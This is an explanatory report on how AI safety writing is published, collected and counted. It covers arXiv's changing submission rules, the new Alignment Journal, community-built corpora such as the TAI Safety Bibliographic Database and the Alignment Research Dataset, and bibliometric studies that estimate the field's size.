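In August 2022, Alignment Forum users debated whether authors should put more of their posts on arXiv. Supporters expected arXiv copies to reach more readers, partly through newsletters that follow arXiv, and to collect citations that would attract more. They also thought a copy would establish who had an idea first, and that authors of machine learning papers could cite it with less risk of looking unserious. One commenter who had prepared evidence summaries for companies and governments said the summaries almost always left out anything that Google Scholar or a publication repository didn't index.

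Supporters thought that converting a suitable post could take less than an hour. Commenters who had tried it reported much higher costs.

| Original post or series | Work or money spent on the conversion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A classification of the ways that optimising a measure can go wrong (Goodhart's law) | About 100 hours, shared among several people | On arXiv; 7 citations in the first year and 50 more by August 2022 |
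| A model of why people work on the theoretical foundations of AI agents | 89 hours by the main author, plus 20 to 60 by David Manheim | On arXiv |
| A series that modelled arguments about AI risk | A few dozen hours of editing, costing a couple of thousand dollars | On arXiv |
| An analysis of "grokking", in which a neural network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data | About $200 for typesetting | Rejected twice |
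| An introduction to the safety of brain-like AI | Paid help with conversion | Rejected; the author used OSF, an open repository |

The 89-hour figure is the most reliable because the author logged the time, while most of the others are estimates from memory. Much of the time on that paper went into new writing, diagrams and citations, which Manheim thought improved it. He didn't think it gained from a more scholarly style or from struggling with the margins. An author who wants only a copy can skip most of the improvements, but then arXiv may reject the paper.

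arXiv twice rejected the grokking analysis that Neel Nanda wrote with Tom Lieberum. Nanda first submitted a PDF printed from the post, which arXiv turned down as a blog post. He then submitted a version typeset in LaTeX, the software most computer scientists use for papers, and arXiv rejected it without giving a reason. Another author had no trouble with a Word document formatted to look like LaTeX, and Manheim said arXiv had accepted a paper of his that he considered poorly researched. Because the results are so inconsistent, authors can't tell in advance whether converting a post will be worth the effort.

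Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher with many papers on arXiv, proposed that any post put there should have at least roughly 300 hours of work behind it. He also recommended the standard format of a major conference, which he thought ruled out automatic exports from a forum. Manheim's examples suggest that 300 hours is too strict. The post on theoretical foundations took less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking, and the total was still well below 300 hours with the conversion included.

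Some participants doubted that arXiv copies were worth having. One thought they would add only status, because a web search on an AI safety topic already brings up forum posts, which are easier to read and search than PDFs. That is a fair point for people who search the web, but not for reviewers who work from a scholarly database. Others pointed out that some authors avoid publicity because they worry that their ideas could speed up AI development. Better indexing would be a disadvantage for them.

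### arXiv's limits since October 2025

Some of the 2022 advice is out of date because arXiv has become stricter. On October 31, it announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof, and The Decoder reported that arXiv would probably reject papers without it. Moderators had been receiving large numbers of such papers, many written with AI. 404 Media quoted arXiv's description of some as "little more than annotated bibliographies".

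This affects the conceptual posts the forums are best known for. In 2022 Hendrycks suggested submitting conceptual and philosophical pieces to arXiv's computers and society category, which is part of the computer science section. A moderator could reasonably class Turner's post as a position paper, since it argues against a widespread assumption. Turner would then need a peer-reviewed venue to accept it before arXiv would consider it. The new practice does not cover experimental posts such as Nanda's, although they still have to pass ordinary moderation.

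In its ordinary moderation, arXiv typically refuses opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work, according to its *Policies for specific content types*. Comments on another paper don't have to be complete papers, but arXiv rarely accepts them unless the other paper is on arXiv. If Anthropic's risk report isn't on arXiv, METR's review of it would probably have to qualify as a full research article.

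Universities can fill part of the gap. The Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors to deposit the reviews and position papers that arXiv now turns away, and gives each deposit a DOI immediately. Independent researchers, who write many of the forum posts, have no university repository to use.

First-time contributors may find it harder to submit to arXiv because they need an endorsement from an established researcher. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in May that arXiv would suspend authors for a year if there was clear evidence, such as invented references, that they had not checked AI-generated text. After the suspension, arXiv would take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue had accepted them.

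Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced arXiv's newest restriction, effective October 1, 2026. Each person can now make up to two new submissions per calendar month and have at most three active at once. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as in September 2024, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

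The limit applies to whoever submits the paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Few forum authors write more than two posts a month that would suit arXiv, so the limit won't affect most of them.

In 2022 several commenters wanted someone to choose the best posts, format them and submit them to arXiv for the authors. One of them worried that arXiv would be suspicious of an account that posted other people's papers. Under the new limit, such an account could submit only 24 a year. A conversion service could still prepare the files, but most authors would have to submit their own.

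An arXiv copy can be updated with later corrections. arXiv limits replacements to one a week, and only after the fifth version, so Turner could have added both his 2022 correction and his 2023 note.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal, a new journal funded by philanthropic donors, could give some posts both peer review and a DOI. It began inviting selected authors to submit in September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its eight senior editors include academics and researchers from AI safety organisations.

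The journal publishes work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. It asks for claims that would still matter if a particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Theorems can meet that test, as can conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". Editors also look for work that at least some alignment researchers should read before anything else. They would like more negative results, including refutations of published work and formalisation attempts that failed for a clear reason.

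Much AI safety research doesn't fit. Editors will decline without review benchmark papers, surveys that lack deep synthesis, evaluations with no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability papers that only report what the researchers found in a model. For now, they are also unlikely to consider work on AI governance.

On these criteria, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a doubtful candidate because most of it describes mechanisms inside one model. METR's review is an even poorer fit because it assesses one company's safety evidence. Turner's post has a better chance because its argument concerns a general training method and the journal accepts conceptual work, although he would probably need to state the claims more formally.

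In plans published by early April 2026, the Alignment Journal said it would provide DOI records and obtain an electronic ISSN. It would charge neither authors nor readers, and would pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 a paper. According to the September announcement, each article will have a permanent, citable version. If the journal registers DOIs as planned, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar should pick up its articles without further work by the authors. Scopus would take longer, as it does with any new journal.

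The journal also requires a copy on arXiv, SSRN, PhilPapers or one of two other preprint servers. This could have blocked position papers in computer science, because arXiv accepts them only after they have passed peer review. The editors avoid this problem by making exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow. Once the journal had accepted such a paper, the author could show arXiv the acceptance and post a copy there.

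Authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference, but the rule doesn't mention forums, so an earlier post should not be a problem. An author whose paper is accepted could then have a forum post, a preprint and a journal article of the same work. A database would need to merge these to avoid counting the work more than once.

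## Corpora compiled by the AI safety community

Several people in AI safety have compiled their own collections of the field's writing. These collections can include forum posts as easily as journal articles, with or without a DOI. But the compilers have to decide which documents are AI safety research, which OpenAlex and Scopus largely don't have to do, and keep adding documents after the first release, often unpaid.

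Some compilers choose documents one at a time. Others write software that copies whole websites, which produces a larger collection but makes it harder to judge each document.

### The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database

Riedel and Deibel released the TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. They wanted to help donors judge the organisations they might fund, and to give later reviewers of the field a starting point. The database is a library in Zotero, a free reference manager, and anyone can download it as a spreadsheet.

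They included a document if it was motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI turn out well and contributed something substantive to meeting it. The document did not have to mention transformative AI, since some academics avoid the term for the sake of appearances. They left out popular books and articles, as well as anything researchers would probably have written even if nobody worried about transformative AI.

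The quality threshold was low enough to include anything that arXiv would accept. But blog and forum posts also had to be well known in the community, which Riedel and Deibel admit was a subjective judgement.

They aimed for comprehensive coverage only of conventionally formatted research since 2016 from 17 organisations that work at least partly on AI safety, such as DeepMind, OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This came to about 360 items. They also included about 570 older documents, blog posts and works by people outside the 17 organisations, but their coverage of these categories was partial.

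The organisations were easy to cover because the compilers could email them for a list of publications, and almost all replied. To find anyone else's work, the compilers had to search the reference lists of earlier reviews, which include only work that a reviewer had already noticed.

The figures for 2020 puzzled them.

| Technical safety documents in the database | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional formats, from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 |
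| Conventional formats, from anyone | 92 | 82 |
| Blog posts and other web content included | 125 | 161 |

Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations for the fall, including the pandemic, a shift towards blog posts, and delays in finding recent papers. Recent papers are harder to find because staff may not have reported them to their organisations yet, and earlier reviews can't cite them. But these delays should also have affected papers on governance and strategy, whose number did not fall. Riedel and Deibel couldn't settle the question and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of the data.

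Readers also disputed which papers belonged. A machine learning researcher who had co-written one of the listed papers noticed that the database included AugMix, a 2019 paper led by Dan Hendrycks, but not another paper Hendrycks had led that year. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would easily have been the most cited 2019 paper in the database. The main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. The researcher thought this bias toward papers with such co-authors would mostly hurt junior PhD students.

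Riedel replied that the list favoured safety organisations, not large ones, because small organisations were the most likely to answer emails. He thought the Hendrycks papers were borderline, since somebody would have written them even without any concern about transformative AI. He added the disputed papers but expected to drop them at the next yearly review. The critic answered that, by that standard, about half of the DeepMind papers should be dropped too, because they covered almost identical topics.

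Riedel and the critic disagreed about whether a compiler should judge a paper by its motive or its results. The critic argued that judging motives encourages compilers to rely on an organisation's reputation, and wanted the list to include early papers that had started a productive line of safety research. Riedel liked the idea but said he was a layman working on a side project and could not tell which papers those were. A non-expert can judge motive fairly quickly, but doing so favours authors whose employers are known for safety work.

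Two other projects reused the database. For one of them, Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built AI Safety Papers, a search site that shows summaries from a newsletter on alignment research next to the papers. One early user searched it for OpenAI's blog article "AI and Compute" and didn't find it, so even a collection made by the field could lack a well-known article published only on the web.

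The database also became a test for text-classification software. A model gets 50 labelled entries and must learn to sort others into "TAI safety research" and "not TAI safety research". Most of the 50 labels look reasonable. For example, a *New York Times* article about AI safety researchers is in the second group, as the rule against popular writing requires. But the first group includes a 2005 paper by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom that estimates how often cosmic disasters destroy planets, and its abstract has nothing to do with AI. Labelling errors like this could cause a model to lose points for correct answers.

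Riedel and Deibel planned to update the database regularly, but the data in AI Safety Papers stop at December 2020. A team that reused the list in 2022 treated it as a 2020 collection and had to add newer papers.

### The annual shallow review

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the third in a yearly series and appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Arb Research produces it with funding from the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving. The reviewers call it shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

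The review organises about 800 links under roughly 70 research agendas, which are groups of papers with similar methods, aims or people. The agenda on sparse coding, the technique behind *Scaling Monosemanticity*, has 44 outputs, a general heading for attacks on current models has 57, and some agendas have only two.

The reviewers define AI safety as technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from doing large, unintended harm. They leave out misuse, policy, strategy, AI rights and general tests of what models can do. Riedel and Deibel include governance and strategy, so it makes little sense to add or compare the two lists' totals.

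According to the review's *Methodology* page, the reviewers collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. They added all Alignment Forum posts, all LessWrong posts tagged as about AI, several people's lists of links, and a year of Twitter. They also ran a broader search for "alignment" and had to filter out papers on sequence indexing, where the word means something else.

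The reviewers ended up with about 3,300 candidate links, though elsewhere on the same page they mention more than 2,000, of which about 700 made it into the review. A language model then screened the links for relevance and assigned them to agendas, but it systematically left things out. The reviewers therefore relaxed the screening, went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. They also sent a draft to ten friends in the field, and then to 50 technical researchers for a quick check of the parts each knew best.

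Some errors still got through. A reader connected with AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, found that the review listed three of the company's outputs with working links but invented titles. It also listed a nonexistent critique with an obvious placeholder as its web address. The reader suspected that a language model had produced the entry, and could not tell how many other sections had the same problem. Anyone using the review as data can avoid invented titles by taking titles from the linked pages.

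The number of links grew from about 200 in 2023 to about 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The reviewers attribute the latest increase partly to a more thorough search and estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year. Growth at that rate would have produced only about 360 links in 2025, so the more thorough search probably accounts for most of the increase.

The reviewers expect the list to become too long to compile by hand, even with help from language models. In the comments, they said they were considering updating it continuously instead of once a year.

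### The Alignment Research Dataset

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) described a much larger collection, scraped from many kinds of source. They thought earlier catalogues omitted relevant sources, were out of date, and were hard to use with software. Their Alignment Research Dataset contains full texts, totalling about 53.5 million words, so researchers can analyse the documents' content as well as count them.

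| Source | Items | Role in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers on alignment | 707 | Alignment research |
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | Alignment research |
| Articles from 14 blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | Alignment research |
| Wiki entries | 582 | Alignment research |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 | Alignment research |
| Newsletter summaries of articles | 420 | Alignment research |
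| Reports outside arXiv (323 available only as PDFs, 49 from *Distill*) | 372 | Alignment research |
| Books | 23 | Alignment research |
| LessWrong posts | 28,259 | Baseline for comparison |
| arXiv papers cited by the 707 | 1,679 | Baseline for comparison |
| arXiv papers on quantum physics | 1,000 | Baseline for comparison |
| Further arXiv papers that a classifier selected | 4,621 | Added after the first analysis |

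The first eight rows contain 6,062 items of alignment research, of which only about 12 percent are arXiv papers. Most of the rest is the sort of material that scholarly databases have trouble covering, though wiki entries and interview transcripts would not count as publications in any of these databases.

Kirchner and colleagues mostly decided on whole websites at a time, much as Scopus's board does. They picked 14 blogs that they considered relevant and took every article, including 278 posts from Qualia Computing, a blog mainly about consciousness, and 479 from MIRI's site, which also carries announcements. They put all LessWrong posts except event announcements into the baseline instead. (The paper gives both 28,259 and 28,252 as the number of posts.) Many LessWrong posts about AI safety never appear on the Alignment Forum, so the baseline contains a good deal of safety writing.

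They chose the arXiv papers more carefully. They started from Riedel and Deibel's database, added papers from two other bibliographies, the newsletter and their own reading, and removed anything that was not about alignment.

#### Five groups of research

To look for subfields, Kirchner and colleagues analysed only the Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers. They used SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, to turn each title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, which is similar for documents on related subjects. If a post had no abstract, they used its first two to five paragraphs instead.

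The researchers then sorted the documents into five groups using k-means, a standard method. They chose five after testing how well different numbers of groups fitted the data, and they acknowledge that the choice was partly subjective. They named the groups by looking at who had written the most in each, and checked the names against the words that recurred.

| Group | Documents | Subject | Usual outlet |
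|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning human preferences and respecting them | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually trained with rewards | arXiv |
| AI governance | 383 | Political, economic and ethical questions | Alignment Forum |

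The groups add up to 3,201 documents, but the two sources have only 2,845 in the previous table. The difference may come from different versions of the data, since the team scraped the forums in March 2022 and again in June.

The three theoretical groups appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and the two applied groups mostly on arXiv. A database that covers arXiv but not the forum therefore misses theoretical work in particular, including most of the largest group.

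#### The papers they had missed

In the team's first chart, the number of arXiv papers dropped sharply after 2019 while forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that the drop came from how they had collected papers, because their starting lists dated largely from 2020 or earlier. This makes it somewhat more likely that delays in finding papers caused the drop that Riedel and Deibel could not explain.

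To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on the SPECTER embeddings to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from the 1,679 papers cited in them. On the fifth of the papers held out from training, the classifier had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it would rate a random alignment paper above a random cited paper three times out of four. It also classified Alignment Forum posts as alignment research and rejected the quantum physics papers.

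The team then ran the classifier on every paper in arXiv's AI section and kept those that scored above 75 percent, which added 4,621 papers. With these included, the number of arXiv papers grew about as fast as the number of forum posts.

The classifier found more than six times as many arXiv papers as the team had gathered by hand. Some were certainly papers the team had missed, but an AUC of 0.75 allows for many mistakes, and even a low error rate adds up over a whole section of arXiv. If the section contained 50,000 papers on other subjects and the classifier wrongly accepted 4 percent of them, it would have added 2,000 papers that do not belong.

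Kirchner and colleagues chose the cutoff by looking at the distribution of scores and reading some of the papers, but they do not report what share of the 4,621 papers a human reader would accept. Adding these papers raised arXiv's share of the alignment research in the dataset from about 12 percent to about half.

### StampyAI's version

StampyAI volunteers, who run the question-and-answer site AISafety.info, took over the dataset and use it for a chatbot that cites its sources. Their Hugging Face page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, lists 14,271 documents. Their version includes only selected LessWrong posts, so it is much smaller than the original including its baseline. They also added sources, including selected EA Forum posts, OpenAI's research articles and the *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

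According to the code's documentation (StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*), the volunteers specify which tags a forum post must have, and a clean-up script marks posts that don't match as invalid and removes them from the chatbot's search index. Forum users attach these tags, so they have some influence over what the dataset counts as safety research. StampyAI still collects entire blogs. People can also suggest individual documents, which the volunteers keep in a separate list.

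StampyAI intended to fetch new articles regularly for its *alignment-research-dataset*, but the public copy has fallen behind. A file listing from August 2024 shows that the last upload was nine months earlier. In 2026 a maintainer wrote on LessWrong that the Hugging Face copy was out of date and the code needed work. The maintainer hoped to return to the project after finishing two others.

The documentation still calls the Hugging Face copy the most current version, but that copy ends around late 2023. Someone who downloads it could easily assume it is up to date and wrongly conclude that AI safety research collapsed after that. The chatbot searches a separate index, which may be more recent.

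### A database compiled by Claude

*I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* is a 2026 LessWrong post by the user Corm, a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety and couldn't find an easy way to search the field's papers and datasets. Corm first asked Claude to find as many AI safety papers and existing lists as it could, which produced about 350 papers. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of those, about 8,000 papers. Claude read the roughly 3,000 that it was confident were about AI safety, summarised and tagged each one, and recorded its authors and year.

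The database held close to 4,000 papers when Corm announced it. Claude also scored the papers for novelty, practical usefulness and computing needs, but Corm advises against relying much on these scores. Anyone can submit a missing paper.

Claude was mainly responsible for deciding what counts as safety research, and Corm does not report comparing Claude's choices with a human reader's. Partway through, Corm switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which did about 70 percent of the reading. The two models may have applied different standards.

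The citation rule has a larger effect on coverage. Corm reports that it favours work related to the 350 starting papers and underrepresents blog posts and other work without an arXiv copy. The rule could also exclude some arXiv papers that are clearly about AI safety. For example, a theoretical paper that cites ten forum posts and only two of the starting papers would not qualify. Corm also describes 2020 and 2021 as likely to have more gaps than later years.

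A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team suggested adding the *Transformer Circuits* site and *Distill*. Corm found that the database had the arXiv versions of all but two of the *Transformer Circuits* papers and nothing from *Distill*. The *Distill* articles have DOIs, so in this case a scholarly database covered them better than a community one.

Commenters also wanted forum posts. Corm's original search had found a few, but Corm had no systematic way to collect them. A StampyAI maintainer offered the group's code as a starting point. Corm later reported finishing a first version, which puts the posts on a separate page of the site, but did not explain how the software had selected them. The page makes the database more useful for finding posts, but the number of posts on it can't be compared with the number of papers until the selection rule is known.

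A similar site checks arXiv daily and uses one of Google's Gemini models to pick out papers relevant to AI safety. It should stay more up to date than a collection that somebody has to rebuild, but it covers only arXiv and two major conferences, so it misses web-only articles.

### Duplicates and updates

Compilers who draw on forums, blogs and arXiv are likely to find the same work more than once, and they handle the duplicates in different ways.

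| Corpus | Who decides what counts | Duplicates | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | Riedel and Deibel | A preprint and its published version share one entry, dated by publication | Search site's data stop at December 2020 |
| Shallow review | The reviewers, after screening by a language model | A work can appear under several agendas | Yearly so far; latest covers the year to November 2025 |
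| Alignment Research Dataset, 2022 | Kirchner and colleagues, plus a classifier for later arXiv papers | Repeats removed from the list of arXiv papers | Scraped in March and June 2022, then passed to StampyAI |
| StampyAI's version | Volunteers, by website and forum tag | Skips items it has already processed | Public copy out of date |
| Corm's database | Claude | Not explained | First version of the forum page finished in 2026 |

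Riedel and Deibel point out that their method shifts papers between years. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory, was available by 2017, but the database counts it in 2020, when a journal published it. As more preprints get published, the totals for earlier years shrink and those for recent years grow, even if researchers produce the same amount every year.

StampyAI's software identifies each item by a key such as its web address, so it does not add the same page twice. A document with two addresses can probably still get in twice. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is an example, because StampyAI collects from both the *Transformer Circuits* site and arXiv. Taking forum posts from LessWrong avoids another kind of duplicate, since every Alignment Forum post also appears there.

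The 2022 dataset includes newsletter summaries of articles that may also appear there in full, so counting its rows could overstate the number of distinct works. In the shallow review, researchers can avoid this problem by counting each link once.

Some compilers also reused earlier corpora. Kirchner and colleagues built on Riedel and Deibel's list, and StampyAI built on Kirchner and colleagues' corpus. Corm's first search used existing lists, though it did not find the Alignment Research Dataset. Two corpora may therefore contain the same items only because they share sources, which is a problem when estimating the field's size from their overlap.

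### The three sample documents in community corpora

Turner published "Reward is not the optimization target" in July 2022, too late for Riedel and Deibel's database and a few weeks too late for the second scrape by Kirchner and colleagues. StampyAI's version probably has it, since LessWrong is one of its sources and the post is about AI. The 2025 shallow review covers only that year's output. Corm's page of forum posts may include it, which readers can check by searching for the title.

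*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* fits the shallow review well, because Lindsey and colleagues published it in March 2025 and interpretability is one of the review's largest sections. StampyAI automatically collects material from the site that hosts the paper, but the paper came out after the last known upload to Hugging Face. It may be one of the two *Transformer Circuits* articles missing from Corm's database, since it has no arXiv copy.

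METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is probably missing from all of these corpora. It dates from October 2026, and METR's website is not on StampyAI's list of sites to scrape, although somebody could suggest the review as an individual document. The next shallow review could include METR's review only if the reviewers treated it as technical research, because they exclude policy work and most work close to policy.

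## What published counts of AI safety research include

Between 2020 and 2026, at least seven groups published counts of AI safety research. All of them started from scholarly databases or conference proceedings, which omit most writing on forums, company sites and nonprofit sites, however AI safety is defined. Only one group added articles from company websites, and only for two of the five companies it compared. Adding the missing documents would change some, but not all, of the groups' conclusions.

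### Searches of Scopus and Web of Science

Juric, Sandic and Brcic made an early attempt to measure the field in *AI safety* (2020). They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for eleven topics, including explainability, value alignment and AI policy. They adjusted the search terms in Scopus until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant, then used the same terms in the other two databases. They retrieved the data on January 26, 2020, and focused on papers from 1985 to 2019. The paper charts yearly counts for each topic but gives no total. The total was at least 3,052, the number of papers with "machine learning" as a keyword.

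Google Scholar could have supplied some blog posts, but Juric and colleagues found its quality uneven and its results hard to explore. About 88 percent of the documents they identified were conference papers or journal articles. They warn that a considerable amount of interesting work appears only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, which makes ideas harder to share and more likely to be reinvented. They also mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons, so no database or community corpus could count it.

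They found few papers on reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, or on interruptibility, which is whether people can safely stop a system. This result depends on where they looked, and they suggest that organisations' decisions not to publish may help explain it. Their finding that research activity rose significantly from 2015 depends less on where they looked, because the Alignment Forum opened in 2018 and adding its posts would only have made the rise steeper.

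Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, covered mostly peer-reviewed research. They searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy". The search, which they finished on November 1, 2023, returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 through snowball sampling, following citations from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 papers after removing those that did not focus on AI, did not clearly give the need for safe AI as a motive, or applied only to one narrow use.

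Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's analysis does not include a detailed study of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which they name as central platforms for some communities. They say a comprehensive analysis would ideally include one. They also warn that they may have missed important arXiv papers, because they left arXiv out of their search and snowball sampling only partly makes up for that.

They sorted the papers by eight types of risk. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system will accept correction. That ranking depends heavily on the choice of databases. Kirchner and colleagues found that most of the theoretical work in their dataset was on the Alignment Forum, so adding its posts would probably enlarge the smallest group. The ranking also depends on the search terms. "Robust" is common in statistics,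 and the search would miss a paper on reward hacking that used none of the three safety words.

"AI Safety for Everyone" mainly argues that AI safety includes a great deal of practical work on current systems, so people should not equate it with preventing human extinction. The 383 papers it reviews provide enough examples to support that argument, no matter how many forum posts are missing. The papers can't show what share of the whole field such work makes up.

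### ETO's classifier and merged corpus

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Documentation* describes a corpus of more than 280 million articles that combines OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, arXiv, the machine learning site Papers with Code, and the Lens, a commercial database. ETO counts a document as an article if it appeared in a journal, on a preprint server or in a similar venue. Combining sources adds articles that one source lacks and another has, but forum posts are largely missing from all of them.

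ETO uses a classifier to find the safety articles. Its staff labelled 2,806 articles as AI safety or not, based on their titles and abstracts. When colleagues relabelled 256 of them, they agreed with the first label 75 percent of the time. In testing, people had labelled as safety research about 73 percent of the articles that the classifier marked that way, and the classifier found about 80 percent of the articles that people had given that label. These errors partly cancel out in a total, but ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

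ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, and its *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. Each total was about 2 percent of AI research. Semafor reported the first count under the headline *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which doesn't mention that ETO counted only indexed articles in English.

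Safety would still make up a small share of AI research if the counts included forum posts. If 45,000 safety articles are 2 percent of AI research, the total is about 2.25 million articles. Adding 10,000 forum posts and web articles would raise safety's share to only about 2.4 percent.

Many forum posts would fail ETO's definition anyway. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines the field broadly, including robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes research agendas and studies of AI safety research. Policy work is less likely to count, and so are articles that mainly reframe a problem, which would probably rule out Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target".

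ETO warns in the *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, the website where it publishes the counts, that they leave out non-public research, such as military projects and commercial work that nobody writes up. The counts also leave out forum posts and company articles, which are public, but the list of limitations does not mention them.

ETO's figures on who publishes are much less stable than its 2 percent figure. American authors contributed to 40 percent of the safety articles in the first count and 30 percent in the second, or about 13,500 of 45,000. ETO then moved the period forward a year to 2019–2024, as *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports, and its *AI safety* page now lists 11,829 American articles, or 21 percent. The same page shows American output growing by 66 percent between 2019 and 2024, so a real decline can't explain the drop in the number of articles. ETO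 had also improved its data on authors' affiliations and revised its classification of research fields, and the drop probably comes from changes like these.

### Counts of conference papers

Three groups collected the papers from leading AI conferences and used a language model to pick out the safety papers. This method avoids many of the problems with database searches because the proceedings list every accepted paper, but it excludes everything published elsewhere.

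*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines whether researchers in AI safety and AI ethics form separate communities. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, mostly from two free catalogues of computer science and language research, and filled in missing abstracts from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML are missing because they were not yet in the official collections.

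Roytburg and Miller say one reason they left out arXiv is that preprints have not passed peer review and so may not represent participation in a community. This is a weak reason in AI safety, where many people take part through forums. Their own paper cites an Alignment Forum post on the difference between giving a system the wrong goal and having it learn a different one. They also worry about counting a paper twice if it is both on arXiv and in a conference, but merging copies would largely solve that.

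Their best reason, which is specific to their method, is that they doubted anyone could find all the relevant preprints without following links from one researcher to another. Sampling that way would select people who are connected to each other, which would distort a study of how connected people are.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of collaborations in their network were between authors from the same field, safety or ethics. The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the corpus, about 22 percent of the total, so it leaves out people who write mainly for forums or journals. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they miss journals, workshops, company reports and influential preprints. Including forum posts might make safety researchers look even more isolated, while including journals that publish both philosophers and engineers might make them look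 less so. The broader claim that the two fields are institutionally separate therefore depends on what the corpus covers, but the narrower finding that safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together at these conferences does not.

Silva and Oduro (2026) used a similar corpus in *Whose Safety?* to examine whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities. They collected main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, of which 69,290 had usable abstracts. One language model screened the titles and abstracts, and a second, more detailed pass confirmed 2,182 safety papers. None of their abstracts named Black or African-diaspora communities.

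Silva also reports that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 percent, were about four topics connected with catastrophic risk: control (limiting the damage an untrusted AI system could do), scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. The results section correctly describes this as a gap in peer-reviewed output, but the discussion wrongly treats it as a fact about AI safety research in general. Silva excludes workshops, journals, preprints and industry reports, and the corpus doesn't contain reports by METR and Anthropic on the risks of their own or others' models. It also leaves out the conferences' tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a paper that tests models for dangerous abilities could well appear.

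Safety research has grown at these conferences even when the missing documents are not counted. Silva found that its share of accepted papers rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, just after Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had finished the search for their 2025 review, so their review does not cover the increase.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, gives similar figures for three of the largest conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It classified 55,794 of their papers from 2019 onward and identified 2,328 as AI safety. The share rose from 0.7 percent in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, and reached 8.3 percent in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. It found 101 papers on the four catastrophic topics, more than Silva did, but these were only 4.3 percent of its safety papers. Nine of the 101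 were on control.

The post acknowledges that its data leave out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, which it calls "a large part of safety work". It says its analysis shows how safety research is entering mainstream AI research, not the state of the whole field. A count like this would also leave out the post itself.

The study also checked which papers were connected to a list of safety organisations and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were. In 2026, it was 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text. The study concludes that most of the growth comes from researchers outside these organisations. That is probably true of conference papers, but the data leave out what these organisations publish on their own sites. Even without those publications, the number of papers connected to these organisations rose from 5 to 150.

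### Comparing companies and universities

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined whether AI companies neglect research on what happens after they release a product. They searched OpenAlex for papers from January 2020 to March 2025 that had an author at one of five companies or six American universities and a term such as "language model" or "GPT" in the title or abstract. To cover web-only articles missing from OpenAlex, they added documents from Anthropic's and OpenAI's sites, including research blog posts but not system cards, product promotions or posts that only duplicated a paper.

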